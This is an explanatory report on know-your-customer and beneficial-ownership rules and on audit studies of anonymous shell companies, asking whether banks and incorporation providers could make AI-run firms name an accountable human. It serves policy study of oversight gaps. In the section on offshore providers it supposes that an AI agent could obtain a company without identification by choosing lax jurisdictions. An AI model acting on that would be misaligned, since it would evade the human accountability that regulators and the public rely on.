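# Know-Your-Customer Checks, Shell-Company Experiments and Whether Financial Gatekeepers Could Make AI-Run Firms Name an Accountable Human

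## What must banks and incorporation providers find out about owners?

Banks and some other businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who their customers are. They record a customer's name and details and verify them against a document or other source. If the customer is a company, they do the same for the human behind it. Governments introduced these checks to fight money laundering and later extended them to terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. Researchers have tested the checks with audit studies, in which they pose as ordinary customers, ask thousands of businesses for untraceable companies or bank accounts, and count how many ask for proof of identity.

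The same checks bear on a newer problem, the AI-run firm, a company in which AI agents make the operating and strategic decisions and no human directs them in practice. Such a firm still needs a legal form, so that it can sign contracts and own things, and a way to receive money. Other businesses supply both. If they all refused to serve a company that named no human, an AI-run firm would have to name one or do without these services. That person should be an accountable human, meaning an identified person who has real power to direct or stop the firm and whom the law can hold answerable for it. An AI-run firm can have an accountable human because someone who could close the company tomorrow has the necessary power, even if they never give the agents an instruction.

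Gatekeepers are private businesses that must by law screen customers before giving them access to the financial system. Banks are the main example, but in many countries incorporation providers, which form and sell companies for clients, are gatekeepers too. Relying on gatekeepers is appealing because the screening system already exists. However, lawmakers designed it to find the owners of money, and the owner on file is not always the person who can direct or stop the firm.

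### Companies and the people behind them

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners. It can own a building, owe a debt, hold a bank account and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when its shares change hands. People form companies partly for this separation, which also makes it easy for owners to hide, because the deed and the bank account are in the company's name.

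A shell company is a registered company with no substantial business of its own. It may have no staff or premises, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Many shells serve ordinary, lawful purposes, such as holding a joint investment for two firms. Others make it harder to trace money to its owner. In the preamble to its bank rule, *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) described a 2013 case in which New York prosecutors indicted 34 alleged members of organised crime groups. One of the alleged rackets had moved millions of dollars of gambling proceeds through shell companies in Cyprus and the United States.

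The legal owner of a company is whoever is listed as holding its shares. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it. In a corner shop these are usually the same person. They differ when another company holds the shares, or when a nominee does. A nominee is a person or firm that holds shares or a post on someone else's behalf.

FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, guidance that the agency reissued in May 2026, contain a worked example of the second case. A company called Customer wants a bank account. Company A and Company B each hold half of its shares, so its legal owners are two companies and no human appears at all. One layer up, Allan has 60% of Company A and Betty has 40%, while Betty, Carl and Diane have a third each of Company B. To find a person's stake in Customer, multiply the shares along each chain and then add the chains together:

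- Allan has 60% of 50%, which is 30%.
- Betty has 40% of 50% through Company A, which is 20%, and a third of 50% through Company B, which is 16⅔%. Her total is 36⅔%.
- Carl and Diane have 16⅔% each.

At a 25% threshold, Allan and Betty are beneficial owners and the other two are not. Although Betty is a minority shareholder in both companies above Customer, she has the largest stake, which nobody would discover by looking at only one layer.

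This arithmetic measures a person's share of the company's value, which can understate her power over it. Suppose someone owns 51% of a holding company that owns 40% of a trading company. Her indirect stake in the trading company is 20.4%, which is under the threshold. But as majority owner she would normally decide how the holding company votes its whole 40%, and that may well be enough to choose the trading company's directors. The rules therefore cover control as well as ownership.

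### From the international standard to the bank

The common standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and assesses countries against them. Its Recommendations are not law, and it does not supervise banks. It puts pressure on governments by publishing its assessments and a list of countries with serious deficiencies. Banks elsewhere become warier of customers from the listed countries.

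Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, which includes KYC checks. Under it, countries should require financial institutions to identify each customer and verify the customer's identity, identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor the account afterwards. An institution that cannot complete these identity checks should not open the account and should consider reporting the applicant to the authorities. Recommendation 22 extends these duties to other businesses, including incorporation providers.

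Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns and controls the companies formed there. Since a revision in 2022, countries have needed an ownership registry (a government record of companies' beneficial owners) or an equally efficient alternative, in addition to any information that companies and their banks hold.

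Legislatures and regulators then turn the Recommendations into binding rules, which banks and incorporation providers apply to their customers. Under the risk-based approach, they must scrutinize riskier customers more closely. For example, an offshore holding company with three layers of shareholders should get closer checks than a local bakery.

FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 10 sets the order in which to look for a company's beneficial owner. The gatekeeper first looks for any human with a controlling ownership stake. FATF gives 25% as an example threshold, and many countries have adopted it. If nobody holds such a stake, or if the gatekeeper doubts that the holder is really in charge, it looks for a human who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint the directors or an agreement among shareholders. If that search also finds nobody, the gatekeeper identifies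 the human who serves as senior managing official, usually the chief executive.

Under that fallback, the record names a senior manager because no one else qualified. She need not own anything, and may take orders from someone the gatekeeper failed to find. The fallback guarantees a name for every company, which is useful, but the name is weak evidence of who is in charge, and weaker still where software manages the company.

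### The American bank rule

US banks apply an ownership test and a control test side by side, rather than in FATF's order. The eCFR's current *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* obliges a bank to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of a company's equity. The bank must also always identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive, managing member, general partner or treasurer. One person can meet both tests, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners under this rule.

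FinCEN illustrates the rule with two examples. In one, John Roe owns 35% of Acme, Inc., nobody else owns as much as 25%, and Jane Doe is its president. The company must name Roe as an owner and Doe, or another senior person, as the one in control. In the other, five siblings each own 20% of Quentin, Inc., and the eldest is its president. Because none of them reaches 25%, the company names only the president, and the bank does not have to find out about the other four.

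Some commenters on the draft asked FinCEN to lower the threshold to 10%, since owners can easily arrange their holdings to stay under 25%. FinCEN agreed that a lower threshold would make evasion harder but kept it at 25%, because a bank might otherwise have to identify and verify as many as eleven people, and because 25% matched the FATF standard and the practice of many other jurisdictions, including EU member states. Banks also don't have to investigate whether shareholders have split their stakes to stay below the threshold, but if staff suspect this, they may have to file a report.

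Other commenters wanted to narrow or drop the control test. FinCEN kept it, reasoning that a company with no 25% owner could otherwise open an account without naming anyone. This test is the part of the American rule that comes closest to requiring an accountable human. In its guidance, FinCEN expects the person named to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its day-to-day operations. A passive investor with a 30% stake may have neither that responsibility nor that access. But the bank needs only one such person, and the company chooses who it is.

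The exceptions loosen the ownership test more than the control test. The rule exempts companies with shares registered under US securities law, regulated banks and several other kinds of entity. A nonprofit corporation has to name only a person in control. If a trust holds 25% or more of a company, the trustee counts as the owner. The trustee can be a law firm or a bank's trust department instead of a human, but the company must still name a human under the control test.

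The bank gets all this from the person who opens the account, who certifies that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Some commenters asked FinCEN to also require a notarised form, a board resolution, or a signer with personal knowledge of the information. FinCEN declined because it thought these requirements would slow down account opening without a matching benefit. It acknowledged that the signer might not personally know about owners behind intermediate companies or nominees.

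The rule covers banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and two kinds of futures firm, but not incorporation providers, such as businesses in Delaware or Wyoming that sell companies. Under this rule, an American company's ownership is checked only if the company goes to a covered institution such as a bank. The federal ownership registry might have filled this gap, but it no longer covers companies formed in the United States.

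FinCEN has changed the rule once in 2026 and proposed another change. Until February, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. A FinCEN order now requires this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast reasonable doubt on what it was told, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), saw little value in repeatedly collecting the same information from a customer. That is fair if the information has not changed, but in 2016 FinCEN had chosen the opening of a new account as a convenient time to obtain current information. A bank that stops checking at each new account relies more on noticing a change of owner itself.

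On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. The proposal would also bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. It would expressly permit banks to ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors justify it. The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* notes that the ownership and control tests would stay the same. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. For now, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), the 2016 rule still applies as modified by the February order, and a further revision that Congress required in the Corporate Transparency Act is separate.

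### The European regulation

The European Union has so far set its rules mainly through directives, which each member state turned into its own law, so the rules vary between countries. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 replaces much of this with rules that apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Unlike the American bank rule, it covers incorporation providers.

The regulation sets the general ownership threshold at 25% or more. Gatekeepers must also check whether anyone controls the company by other means, even if they have found a large shareholder. If they exhaust every means and find no beneficial owner, they must record that they found none and identify the senior managers as senior managers. This is more honest than listing a manager as the owner, and it would let an investigator see at once which companies had given only a manager's name.

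National supervisors will continue to oversee most gatekeepers, including incorporation providers. A new EU body in Frankfurt, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, will coordinate these supervisors. From 2028 it will also directly supervise some high-risk financial institutions that operate across borders, initially about 40.

### What a check can establish

Suppose a company applies for an account, names a retired schoolteacher as its sole owner and director, and sends a copy of her passport. The passport is genuine and she is a real person, but she has never given the company an instruction and would not know how to.

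A KYC check can succeed or fail at each of three tasks, which are asking for a human, verifying that person's identity, and establishing that the person controls the firm. Success at one is little evidence of success at the next. A provider that sells a company to anyone with a credit card never asks for a human. One that accepts a forged passport asks but fails to verify the identity. The schoolteacher's bank asked for a human and correctly verified her identity, but she does not control the firm, and the bank does not know who does.

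The audit studies of shell companies mainly measure how often a provider or bank insists on identification before it makes an offer. The American rule also requires banks to verify the beneficial owner's identity, but a bank need not deal with her directly and may accept a photocopy of her driving licence or passport from the company's representative. The representative could therefore submit a genuine document without its holder's knowledge, unless the bank chooses to contact her, which FinCEN lists as one of several possible verification methods.

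American banks have a much lighter duty to check who controls a company. When FinCEN proposed the rule, it explained that banks would have to verify that the named person exists, but not that she is a beneficial owner. The final rule lets a bank rely on what the company says about its owners unless the bank knows of something that would reasonably call the information into question. The company may not lawfully name a nominee or "straw man", but complying is the company's responsibility, not the bank's. FinCEN's reason was that banks generally had no source to consult other than the company itself.

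Several commenters concluded that names nobody can check are not worth the cost of collecting. Law enforcement agencies disagreed. They argued that a verified person with some link to a company gives investigators someone to question, even if she turns out not to be the owner, and that a false statement about ownership helps prosecutors prove guilty intent. They also expected the requirement to deter some criminals. These are good reasons to collect names, but they mostly apply after a crime, when an investigator has the time and legal powers to trace whoever recruited the schoolteacher. An accountable human has to be able to stop the firm while it is still running, and keeping the schoolteacher's passport on file does not identify anyone who can do that.

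The rule also requires a natural person with authority to open the account to certify the company's answers, since the company cannot certify on its own behalf. An American bank that follows the rule should therefore have on record the name of at least one human who vouched for those answers, whether or not that person has any say in what the company does.

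## How often is a shell company offered with no identification?

Incorporation providers advertise openly, so a researcher can find out what identification they ask for by writing to them as a customer. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman 2010) describes an early attempt. Jason Sharman, a political scientist then at Griffith University in Australia, emailed 54 providers in 22 countries under his own name. He said he needed a company for an international consultancy project and stressed confidentiality and low tax. He chose consultancy because consulting fees are a common cover for bribes and other illicit payments.

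Forty-five providers replied with a suitable type of company and a price. Twenty-eight asked for official identification, typically a copy of the customer's passport certified by a notary. The other 17 (38%) asked for no identity document, only a credit card and an address for the paperwork. Sharman counted these offers as anonymous because banks issue cards to companies, and a customer can also pay with someone else's card.

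He then asked the 17 for a bank account to go with the company. Twelve now required notarised identification. The table splits the results between offshore centres and members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| | Offshore centres | United States | Other OECD countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 35 | 4 | 15 | 54 |
| Made a valid offer | 28 | 4 | 13 | 45 |
| Wanted no identification for the company | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
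| Also offered an account without notarised identification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Five out of 45 is 11%. Sharman remarked that an optimist could say the rules had worked almost 90% of the time, while a pessimist would point out that a criminal can keep asking. The two stages also used different tests of anonymity. A provider counted as anonymous at the first stage only if it asked for no document, but at the second stage it could ask for a plain scan of one, so the five accounts were not all as anonymous as the 17 companies.

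Sharman looked for missing identification rather than complicated ownership. Investigators can work through a chain of companies and trusts as long as someone in the chain holds proof of who the client is. They can get that proof through a court order, diplomatic pressure or a disloyal employee. In 2006 German intelligence paid €4.2 million to a former employee of a Liechtenstein bank for the details of 4,500 accounts. If the provider never collected proof of the client's identity, none of these methods can produce it.

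He also completed several purchases. A British provider formed a company for him in less than a day, for £515.95, after he spent 45 minutes filling in online forms. It came with a nominee director and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. In 2009 he bought two more companies to compare their bank accounts. For a Seychelles company, the most secretive a provider in Singapore could offer, a bank in Cyprus demanded a notarised passport copy, a bank reference, a utility bill and custody of the only share certificate. For a Nevada company, one of the five largest American banks opened an online account on a plain scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. A journalist from the American broadcaster NPR made a similar comparison in 2012. Sharman's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (Good Authority, 2016) recounts that a firm in Belize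 followed the identification rule but a firm in Delaware did not.

Sharman acknowledged that his sample was small, and only four of his providers were American. He found most of them through trade directories, magazine advertisements and Google, which favour large firms with a public profile. He argued that such firms are probably more careful than those that rely on word of mouth, and that a criminal, unlike him, would be willing to forge documents. So if he could get an anonymous company, criminals could too. This is a good argument that such companies were available, but weaker evidence of how often a provider would sell one to a stranger with something to hide, since a provider may well relax when the customer is a real Australian whose name it can look up.

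### Twenty-one invented consultants

Sharman then joined two other political scientists, Michael Findley of the University of Texas at Austin and Daniel Nielson of Brigham Young University (BYU), in a much larger audit study, whose first round ran in 2010–11. Many countries do not license incorporation providers, so the researchers had no complete list to sample from. As they explained in their 2012 report, *Global Shell Games*, they built their own by searching Google for terms such as "company formation" and "business law" for every country. They found 3,773 providers, of which 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in offshore centres and 1,039 in developing countries.

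The customers were 21 fictitious consultants, each with one of the most common male names in his supposed home country. Those from countries where English is not the native language made a couple of spelling or grammar mistakes. The consultants wanted a company to limit their liability, cut their taxes and keep their business confidential, the usual reasons customers give. The standard email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider would need.

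The researchers sent the emails from the United States through proxy servers to make them appear to come from Europe or East Asia. If a provider had not answered within about a week, they wrote again. If it answered without mentioning documents, they asked about documents specifically. They approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, to make it less likely to notice the experiment. They also varied the customer's nationality and the wording at random, to test whether riskier customers got closer scrutiny. The overall rates pool these versions, so they reflect the mix of customers the researchers chose rather than the customers providers usually meet.

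Two people coded each reply separately, following a written manual, and a senior researcher settled any disagreements. A compliant provider asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo document. One in St Kitts, for example, wanted certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus two reference letters sent directly by their authors. A partly compliant provider asked for some identification but did not insist on a certified photo document. A non-compliant provider offered a company without asking for any identity documents. One American provider told the customer that he only needed to supply a name for his new company. The other two categories were refusals and no response.

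The coding covers two of the three tasks of a KYC check, asking for a human and, in part, verifying that person's identity. It does not measure the third, checking whether the passport holder controls the company.

The providers did not know they were part of a study. A university ethics board had approved the research, and the researchers argued that firms that break rules will not admit it if asked directly. They estimated that a reply took three to five minutes, and they thought that knowing more about how the rules work could help reduce serious crime. They bought no companies in this study because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a criminal offence. When a provider replied with its requirements, they thanked it and said that their needs had been met. They also destroyed the information that identified individual firms so that nobody could penalise a firm for its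 answer.

By their estimate, the replies took the whole industry between about 140 and 230 hours. That excludes the time of staff who read an email and ignored it, and of any police officers who heard about one, since a few providers threatened to report the customer. Another objection concerns consent. *Subjects' and scholars' views on the ethics of political science field experiments* notes that people in such studies do not consent and typically never learn that they took part. US research rules allow this, but it is in tension with the principle of voluntary participation. McDermott and Hatemi (2020), in *Ethics in field experimentation*, called for new standards to protect the public from unwanted manipulation. Both articles concern field experiments in general. The objection seems weaker for businesses answering a routine sales enquiry than for, say, voters receiving misleading political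 messages, but the staff who answered still spent time on customers who did not exist.

### Three ways to state the rate

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives counts for 7,146 approaches in the first round. Providers did not reply to 4,365 and refused 747. They gave a compliant or partly compliant reply to 1,418 and a non-compliant reply to 616. Other accounts of the study give slightly different totals, with 7,466 approaches in the 2012 report and 7,456 in Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary for a research network.

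The 616 non-compliant replies are:

- 9% of all 7,146 approaches
- 22% of the 2,781 replies
- 30% of the 2,034 replies that did not refuse the customer

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 9% is the rate per approach, so it indicates how much work it would take to find such an offer by emailing providers at random. The 22% is the rate among providers that replied. The 30% is the share of willing sellers who would sell without seeing any identification, and of the three it comes closest to measuring how strict the market is. A repeat of the experiment in 2020–21 found a similar rate per approach, 10%.

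Press accounts often used a larger figure. BYU's *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds* opened by claiming that nearly half of incorporation providers around the world do not collect the identification that the law requires. This figure combines the 616 non-compliant replies with the partly compliant ones, which made up 10.2% of approaches, or about 730. The total is about 1,350 of 2,781 replies, or 48%. The figure is a share of replies, not of providers, and more than half of the 1,350 did ask for some identification.

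The other 52% of replies include refusals, which make up 27% of all replies, so providers asked for certified photo identification in only about 25%. Sharman's statement in Good Authority that about half of the firms that replied asked for the proper documents is therefore an overstatement, unless refusals count as asking.

Partial compliance is more serious for some uses of identification than for others. A plain scan of a passport, which American banks may also accept, is easier to fake than a certified copy, but it gives an investigator a name and a face to start from. The 22% matters more than the 48% when the question is whether a company can exist with no human on file.

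### The Dodgy Shopping Count

The researchers also reported a Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches a customer needs to make to get one non-compliant offer. A higher count means that untraceable companies are harder to get. For the first round as a whole, the count was 11.6 (7,146 approaches divided by 616 non-compliant offers).

Because this is an average, many customers would succeed sooner. If each approach independently has a 9% chance of success, a customer has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within eight emails. The count also favors the industry because it treats silence, refusal and a request for an uncertified scan as equivalent to full compliance, since the customer doesn't get an untraceable company from that provider in any of these cases.

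Offshore centres had a count of more than 25, developing countries about 12 and OECD countries about 10. In other words, about 4% of approaches to offshore providers produced an offer without identification, compared with about 10% in the OECD. This agrees with Sharman's smaller study and contradicts the usual picture of tropical tax havens undermining rules that rich countries uphold. (Offshore centres had tightened their regulation, partly under pressure from those same rich countries.)

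The 2012 report gives a lower count for the OECD, 7.8, probably because the researchers ran most of the American approaches as a separate experiment. The 7.8 comes from the international sample, which included only 63 American providers. Adding the US sample, which had a count of 10.9, would raise the OECD figure to about 10. The OECD did worse than the other two groups on either figure.

The count could not be calculated for countries with no non-compliant replies, because it would mean dividing by zero. Eight of the countries that received at least 25 approaches were in this group, including the Cayman Islands, Jersey, the Bahamas and Denmark. The researchers plotted them at 100. But a perfect record over so few approaches can be luck. If a country's true rate were the global 9%, there would be about a one in ten chance of getting no non-compliant replies in 25 independent approaches.

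Providers can also behave differently in places with the same count. Cayman providers usually asked for certified documents, while many Danish ones asked for identification without certification. In Utah, which also scored well among American states, providers mostly refused or did not answer.

A country's FATF grades are a poor guide to whether its providers comply. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, sent 2,161 requests to 1,639 providers in 176 countries and compared the results with FATF's assessments of those countries. The grades for customer due diligence, by banks and by other businesses, did not significantly predict compliance. The grades for information on company ownership did, but they explained less than 4% of the variation.

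### The United States

Most approaches to American providers got no reply, and the providers that did reply were often lax about identification. The researchers made 2,996 approaches and received 660 replies, of which 324 were refusals, 62 were compliant or partly compliant, and 274 were non-compliant. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for all other countries.

| | United States | Everywhere else | All |
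|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 2,996 | 4,150 | 7,146 |
| No reply | 2,336 | 2,029 | 4,365 |
| Refused | 324 | 423 | 747 |
| Asked for identification, certified or not | 62 | 1,356 | 1,418 |
| Asked for none | 274 | 342 | 616 |
| Asked for none, as a share of approaches | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Asked for none, as a share of replies | 42% | 16% | 22% |
| Asked for none, as a share of replies that did not refuse | 82% | 20% | 30% |

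Providers willing to do business asked for no identification in about four in five replies from the United States, compared with one in five elsewhere. As a share of all approaches, the two rates are almost the same, but only because 78% of approaches in the United States went unanswered, compared with 49% elsewhere. The global 30% therefore averages two very different markets, and would change a good deal if the sample contained fewer American firms.

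Law firms account for some of the American providers that didn't reply. In the US sample, 17% of business law firms replied, compared with 56% of specialist incorporation services, so a customer who skipped the law firms would have had a much easier time than the national count suggests. In Griffith University's *New rules fail to clean out dirty money* (2012), Sharman said that Kenya was the only country where untraceable companies were easier to get than from American incorporation services. Providers in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most likely to offer one, which the researchers found especially worrying because those states sell the most companies to foreigners. Full compliance was very rare in the US sample, where only 10 of the 1,722 providers asked for certified documents.

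### What silence means

How to interpret the results depends heavily on why providers left 61% of approaches unanswered. Some may have found the email suspicious and ignored it, which the researchers call soft screening. In that case the rule was working, since a suspicious customer got no company. Other firms may never answer foreign strangers, because they serve only local clients, have enough work already or are badly organised. These "never-responders" would have ignored an honest customer too, so their silence is not evidence of how they treat risk.

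To test whether providers had stayed silent because the request looked suspicious, the researchers wrote again to those that had not answered any of their emails. They used a different name from a low-risk country and asked only whether the firm was still in business and helping customers, without mentioning tax, liability or confidentiality. Of the silent providers, 91% in the international sample and 92% in the American one ignored this email as well. Most silence therefore had little to do with the suspicious parts of the original request. Those parts also seem to have had little effect on refusals, since high-risk customers did not get noticeably more of them than low-risk ones.

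This evidence is good but incomplete. The test covered only providers that had never answered, so it cannot show why a firm might answer one approach and ignore the other. A firm may also ignore all unsolicited email from abroad as a crude precaution, and the researchers could not tell such a firm from one whose spam filter had caught all their messages. Emails that hinted at terrorist financing got fewer replies than the harmless version, so some screening was deliberate.

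If most silent firms are never-responders, they are not really part of the market a foreign customer faces, and the 22% and 30% rates describe that market better than the 9%. The Dodgy Shopping Count still fairly measures the effort required of someone who writes to providers at random and can't know in advance which will answer. BYU's account quotes the researchers as saying that a shady customer would need to contact fewer than four firms on average. That implies a success rate above 25%, which is possible only if the firms that never reply are left out.

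### From an offer to a company

The 616 non-compliant replies were only offers made by email, and nobody knows how many would have led to a company. Some providers might have asked for a passport once the customer placed an order, so the study may overstate how easy it is to stay anonymous. It may also understate this, because a provider that asked for certified documents in its first email might have dropped the requirement for a persistent customer or accepted a forgery. The researchers could not test either possibility without signing papers in a false name.

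Sharman's earlier purchases are the best evidence that such offers can be genuine, but he made only a few, and he was a real customer. One Wyoming provider offered him a company with an American bank account and proposed to use an employee's Social Security number to get the company's tax number. By the time he tried to buy the company, a change in Wyoming law had stopped the service.

The invented consultants did all their business by email, and the providers that made the 616 offers had seen no evidence of a human beyond the name at the bottom of a message. An AI agent could have written the same emails. Completing a purchase can take a little more. The British provider that sold Sharman his company wanted signed documents before it issued the bearer shares, but it did not ask for proof that the signature was his.

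## What makes an incorporation provider ask for identification?

The first-round rates pool the replies to many different emails. In some, an ordinary consultant from a country like Norway asked what paperwork he would need. In others, he worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia or offered to pay extra for secrecy. The researchers assigned the versions to providers at random, so any difference in the replies too large to be chance must come from the email. Comparing the versions therefore shows how much providers react to the customer. The differences between providers in different countries, which show how much they react to their own governments, were much larger.

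### How the researchers varied the emails

The standard version, which the researchers called the placebo, came from a consultant in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway, Austria or New Zealand. The other versions kept the same request for a confidential company and changed something else:

- **FATF:** he mentioned that FATF requires identification, but still wanted to disclose as little as possible.
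- **Penalties:** he added that breaking the rules could lead to legal penalties, and said he would rather not give personal information.
- **Norms:** he wrote that most countries had signed up to the standards and that reputable businessmen want to do the right thing, then asked to avoid disclosure anyway.
- **IRS:** he mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforces disclosure. Only American providers received this version.
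- **Premium:** he offered to pay more for confidentiality.
- **Corruption:** he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement.
- **Terrorism:** he was a citizen of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for an Islamic charity.

Allred and colleagues first grouped providers by type of country and by whether they were law firms or specialist incorporation services, then randomised within each group so that each version went to a similar mix of firms. Identical emails might have revealed the experiment if two providers had compared them, so the team wrote 33 different texts and inserted the wording for each version into them.

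The FATF, penalties and norms versions do not isolate the effect of legal information, because in each one the customer cites a rule and then hints that he would like to get around it. A provider might be reacting to the rule or to the hint.

### Citing the rules

Zimmerman gives the counts for most versions. The table shows them as percentages of approaches in the international sample.

| Version | Approaches | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified photo identification | Wanted other identification | Wanted none |
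|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| FATF | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Premium | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

About 9% of approaches produced an offer without identification, whether or not the customer cited the FATF rule. This counts against the managerial school, which holds that people often break international rules because they don't know or understand them. About 70% of firms surveyed after the experiment did not know of the FATF standards, but telling providers about them made almost no difference. A regulator's letter might have had more effect than a remark from a customer who wanted secrecy.

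Appeals to penalties and norms did no better. The penalties version led to a request for certified identification in 15.9% of approaches, compared with 18.9% for the placebo. Allred and colleagues, who used a slightly smaller sample, report 16.0% for the norms version and 19.5% for the placebo. The researchers had expected both appeals to increase requests. Neither decrease was statistically significant in the smaller sample, so the safest reading is that the appeals had little or no effect.

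The IRS version reduced offers without identification among American providers from 11.1% of approaches to 7.6%. Offers fell because fewer providers replied: 80% of approaches got no reply, compared with 73%. Zimmerman describes the fall as an increase in compliance, but her table shows that only 0.4% of approaches in each version led to a request for certified documents. One plausible reason for the effect is that the IRS can investigate an American firm and FATF cannot. But the FATF version produced offers without identification in 9.8% of American approaches, and its difference from the IRS version is small enough to be chance.

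### Offering money and signalling risk

*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reported that offering a premium reduced compliance, but its table does not show that the extra money helped customers avoid identification. Among providers offered a premium, 14.2% asked for certified identification, compared with 18.9% of the others. The share offering a company without any identification was also lower, at 6.0% compared with 8.7%, though that difference could be chance. More providers failed to reply when offered a premium. A customer who offered extra money would have needed about 17 approaches to get an untraceable company, compared with between 11 and 12 for one who did not.

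The corruption version directly tests the risk-based approach, under which a government procurement official from a corrupt country should face more questions than a Norwegian consultant. More providers ignored the official, but he was offered companies without being asked for identification just as often. Among providers that replied and did not refuse, 23% asked him for no identification, compared with 20% for the placebo, so those willing to deal with him were no stricter and may have been slightly laxer.

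The terrorism version had the largest effect, cutting offers to incorporate without identification from 8.7% to 5.4% in the international sample and from 11.1% to 5.7% in the American one. Again, this was mainly because fewer providers replied. In the international sample, 58% of these emails got no reply, compared with 45% for the placebo. Requests for certified identification also fell as a share of emails sent, although Zimmerman writes that this version improved compliance. Providers that still wanted the business were only slightly stricter, as 17% asked for no identification, compared with 20% for the placebo.

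The rules partly succeed when providers ignore this customer, because he doesn't get a company from them. But the email changed his nationality as well as his job, and some providers may have ignored him out of prejudice against his country rather than because they had assessed his risk. Even this customer would, on average, have received an offer that required no identification after about 18 approaches.

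### Several articles from the same emails

These results appear in several journal articles that are not independent confirmations of each other. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's 2013 article, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, covered 1,264 firms in 182 countries. Their 2015 article covered 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States. All three researchers also worked on the 2017 article by Allred and colleagues, which covered 1,639 firms.

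The later articles appear to use mostly the same emails. Allred and colleagues analysed 1,057 placebo approaches, 370 approaches that mentioned FATF and 366 that mentioned penalties. The corresponding figures in Zimmerman's table are 1,118, 391 and 383, and the rates of each kind of reply are nearly the same. In *Does International Law Matter?*, Baradaran, Findley and colleagues also asked whether providers comply because they fear penalties or because they want to behave properly. Without evidence of separate fieldwork, that article should not count as a replication either.

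Every version is compared with the same placebo group, so if providers in that group happened to be unusually strict, all the other versions would look worse at prompting requests for identification than they really were. In the table, all five of the other versions produced fewer requests for certified identification than the placebo did, which gives some reason for caution. These may be five real effects in the same direction, or part of the pattern may come from an unusually strict placebo group.

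In 2013 the researchers reported that mentioning penalties significantly reduced both replies and compliance, but neither effect was significant in the larger sample of the 2017 article. The only significant change in that sample was in refusals, which fell from 10.7% to 7.7%. The 2013 result is therefore poor evidence that mentioning penalties backfires.

### What providers say and what they do

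After the field experiment, the researchers surveyed the same firms, asking openly how they treat customers, a method that doesn't require deception. Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) compared the survey with the field experiment in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, and concluded that the results point to potential problems in applying the results of survey experiments to real behaviour.

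Researchers posed as customers because firms that break rules are unlikely to admit it to someone studying them. The same problem affects other evidence on KYC checks, including questionnaires, industry statements and, to a lesser extent, inspections that firms know about in advance. Sharman (2016) discusses internal records leaked to journalists from two offshore providers, Commonwealth Trust and Portcullis Trustnet. These records are better evidence than survey answers because neither firm expected outsiders to read them. They show some failures to identify owners, but many more cases in which the firms required proof of identity.

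### Why offshore providers asked more often

The provider's country made far more difference than anything the customer wrote. In the sample Allred and colleagues analysed, providers in tax havens asked for certified identification in response to 36.5% of approaches, compared with about 14% in OECD countries and 10% in developing countries. Providers offered to incorporate without any identification in 4.8% of cases in tax havens, 13.1% in OECD countries and 7.9% in developing countries. An AI agent seeking a company for an AI-run firm would gain more from choosing the right country than from wording its request carefully.

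Sharman's explanation is that offshore governments license and inspect incorporation providers. A licensed provider can lose its whole business if an inspector finds files without passport copies. He argues that outside pressure led many of these governments to act. In June 2000 FATF began publishing a blacklist of countries that did not cooperate against money laundering. Small financial centres were especially exposed because they depended on selling companies to foreigners and had little political power to resist. Most OECD countries never faced similar pressure, and the United States and Australia did not license incorporation providers at all.

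He sets out four conditions for this system to work:

1. The government licenses incorporation providers.
2. It inspects them and punishes those that do not collect proof of identity.
3. Where several intermediaries serve the same client, each has access to the owner's identity.
4. Providers can pass information to the authorities quickly without fear that clients will sue them.

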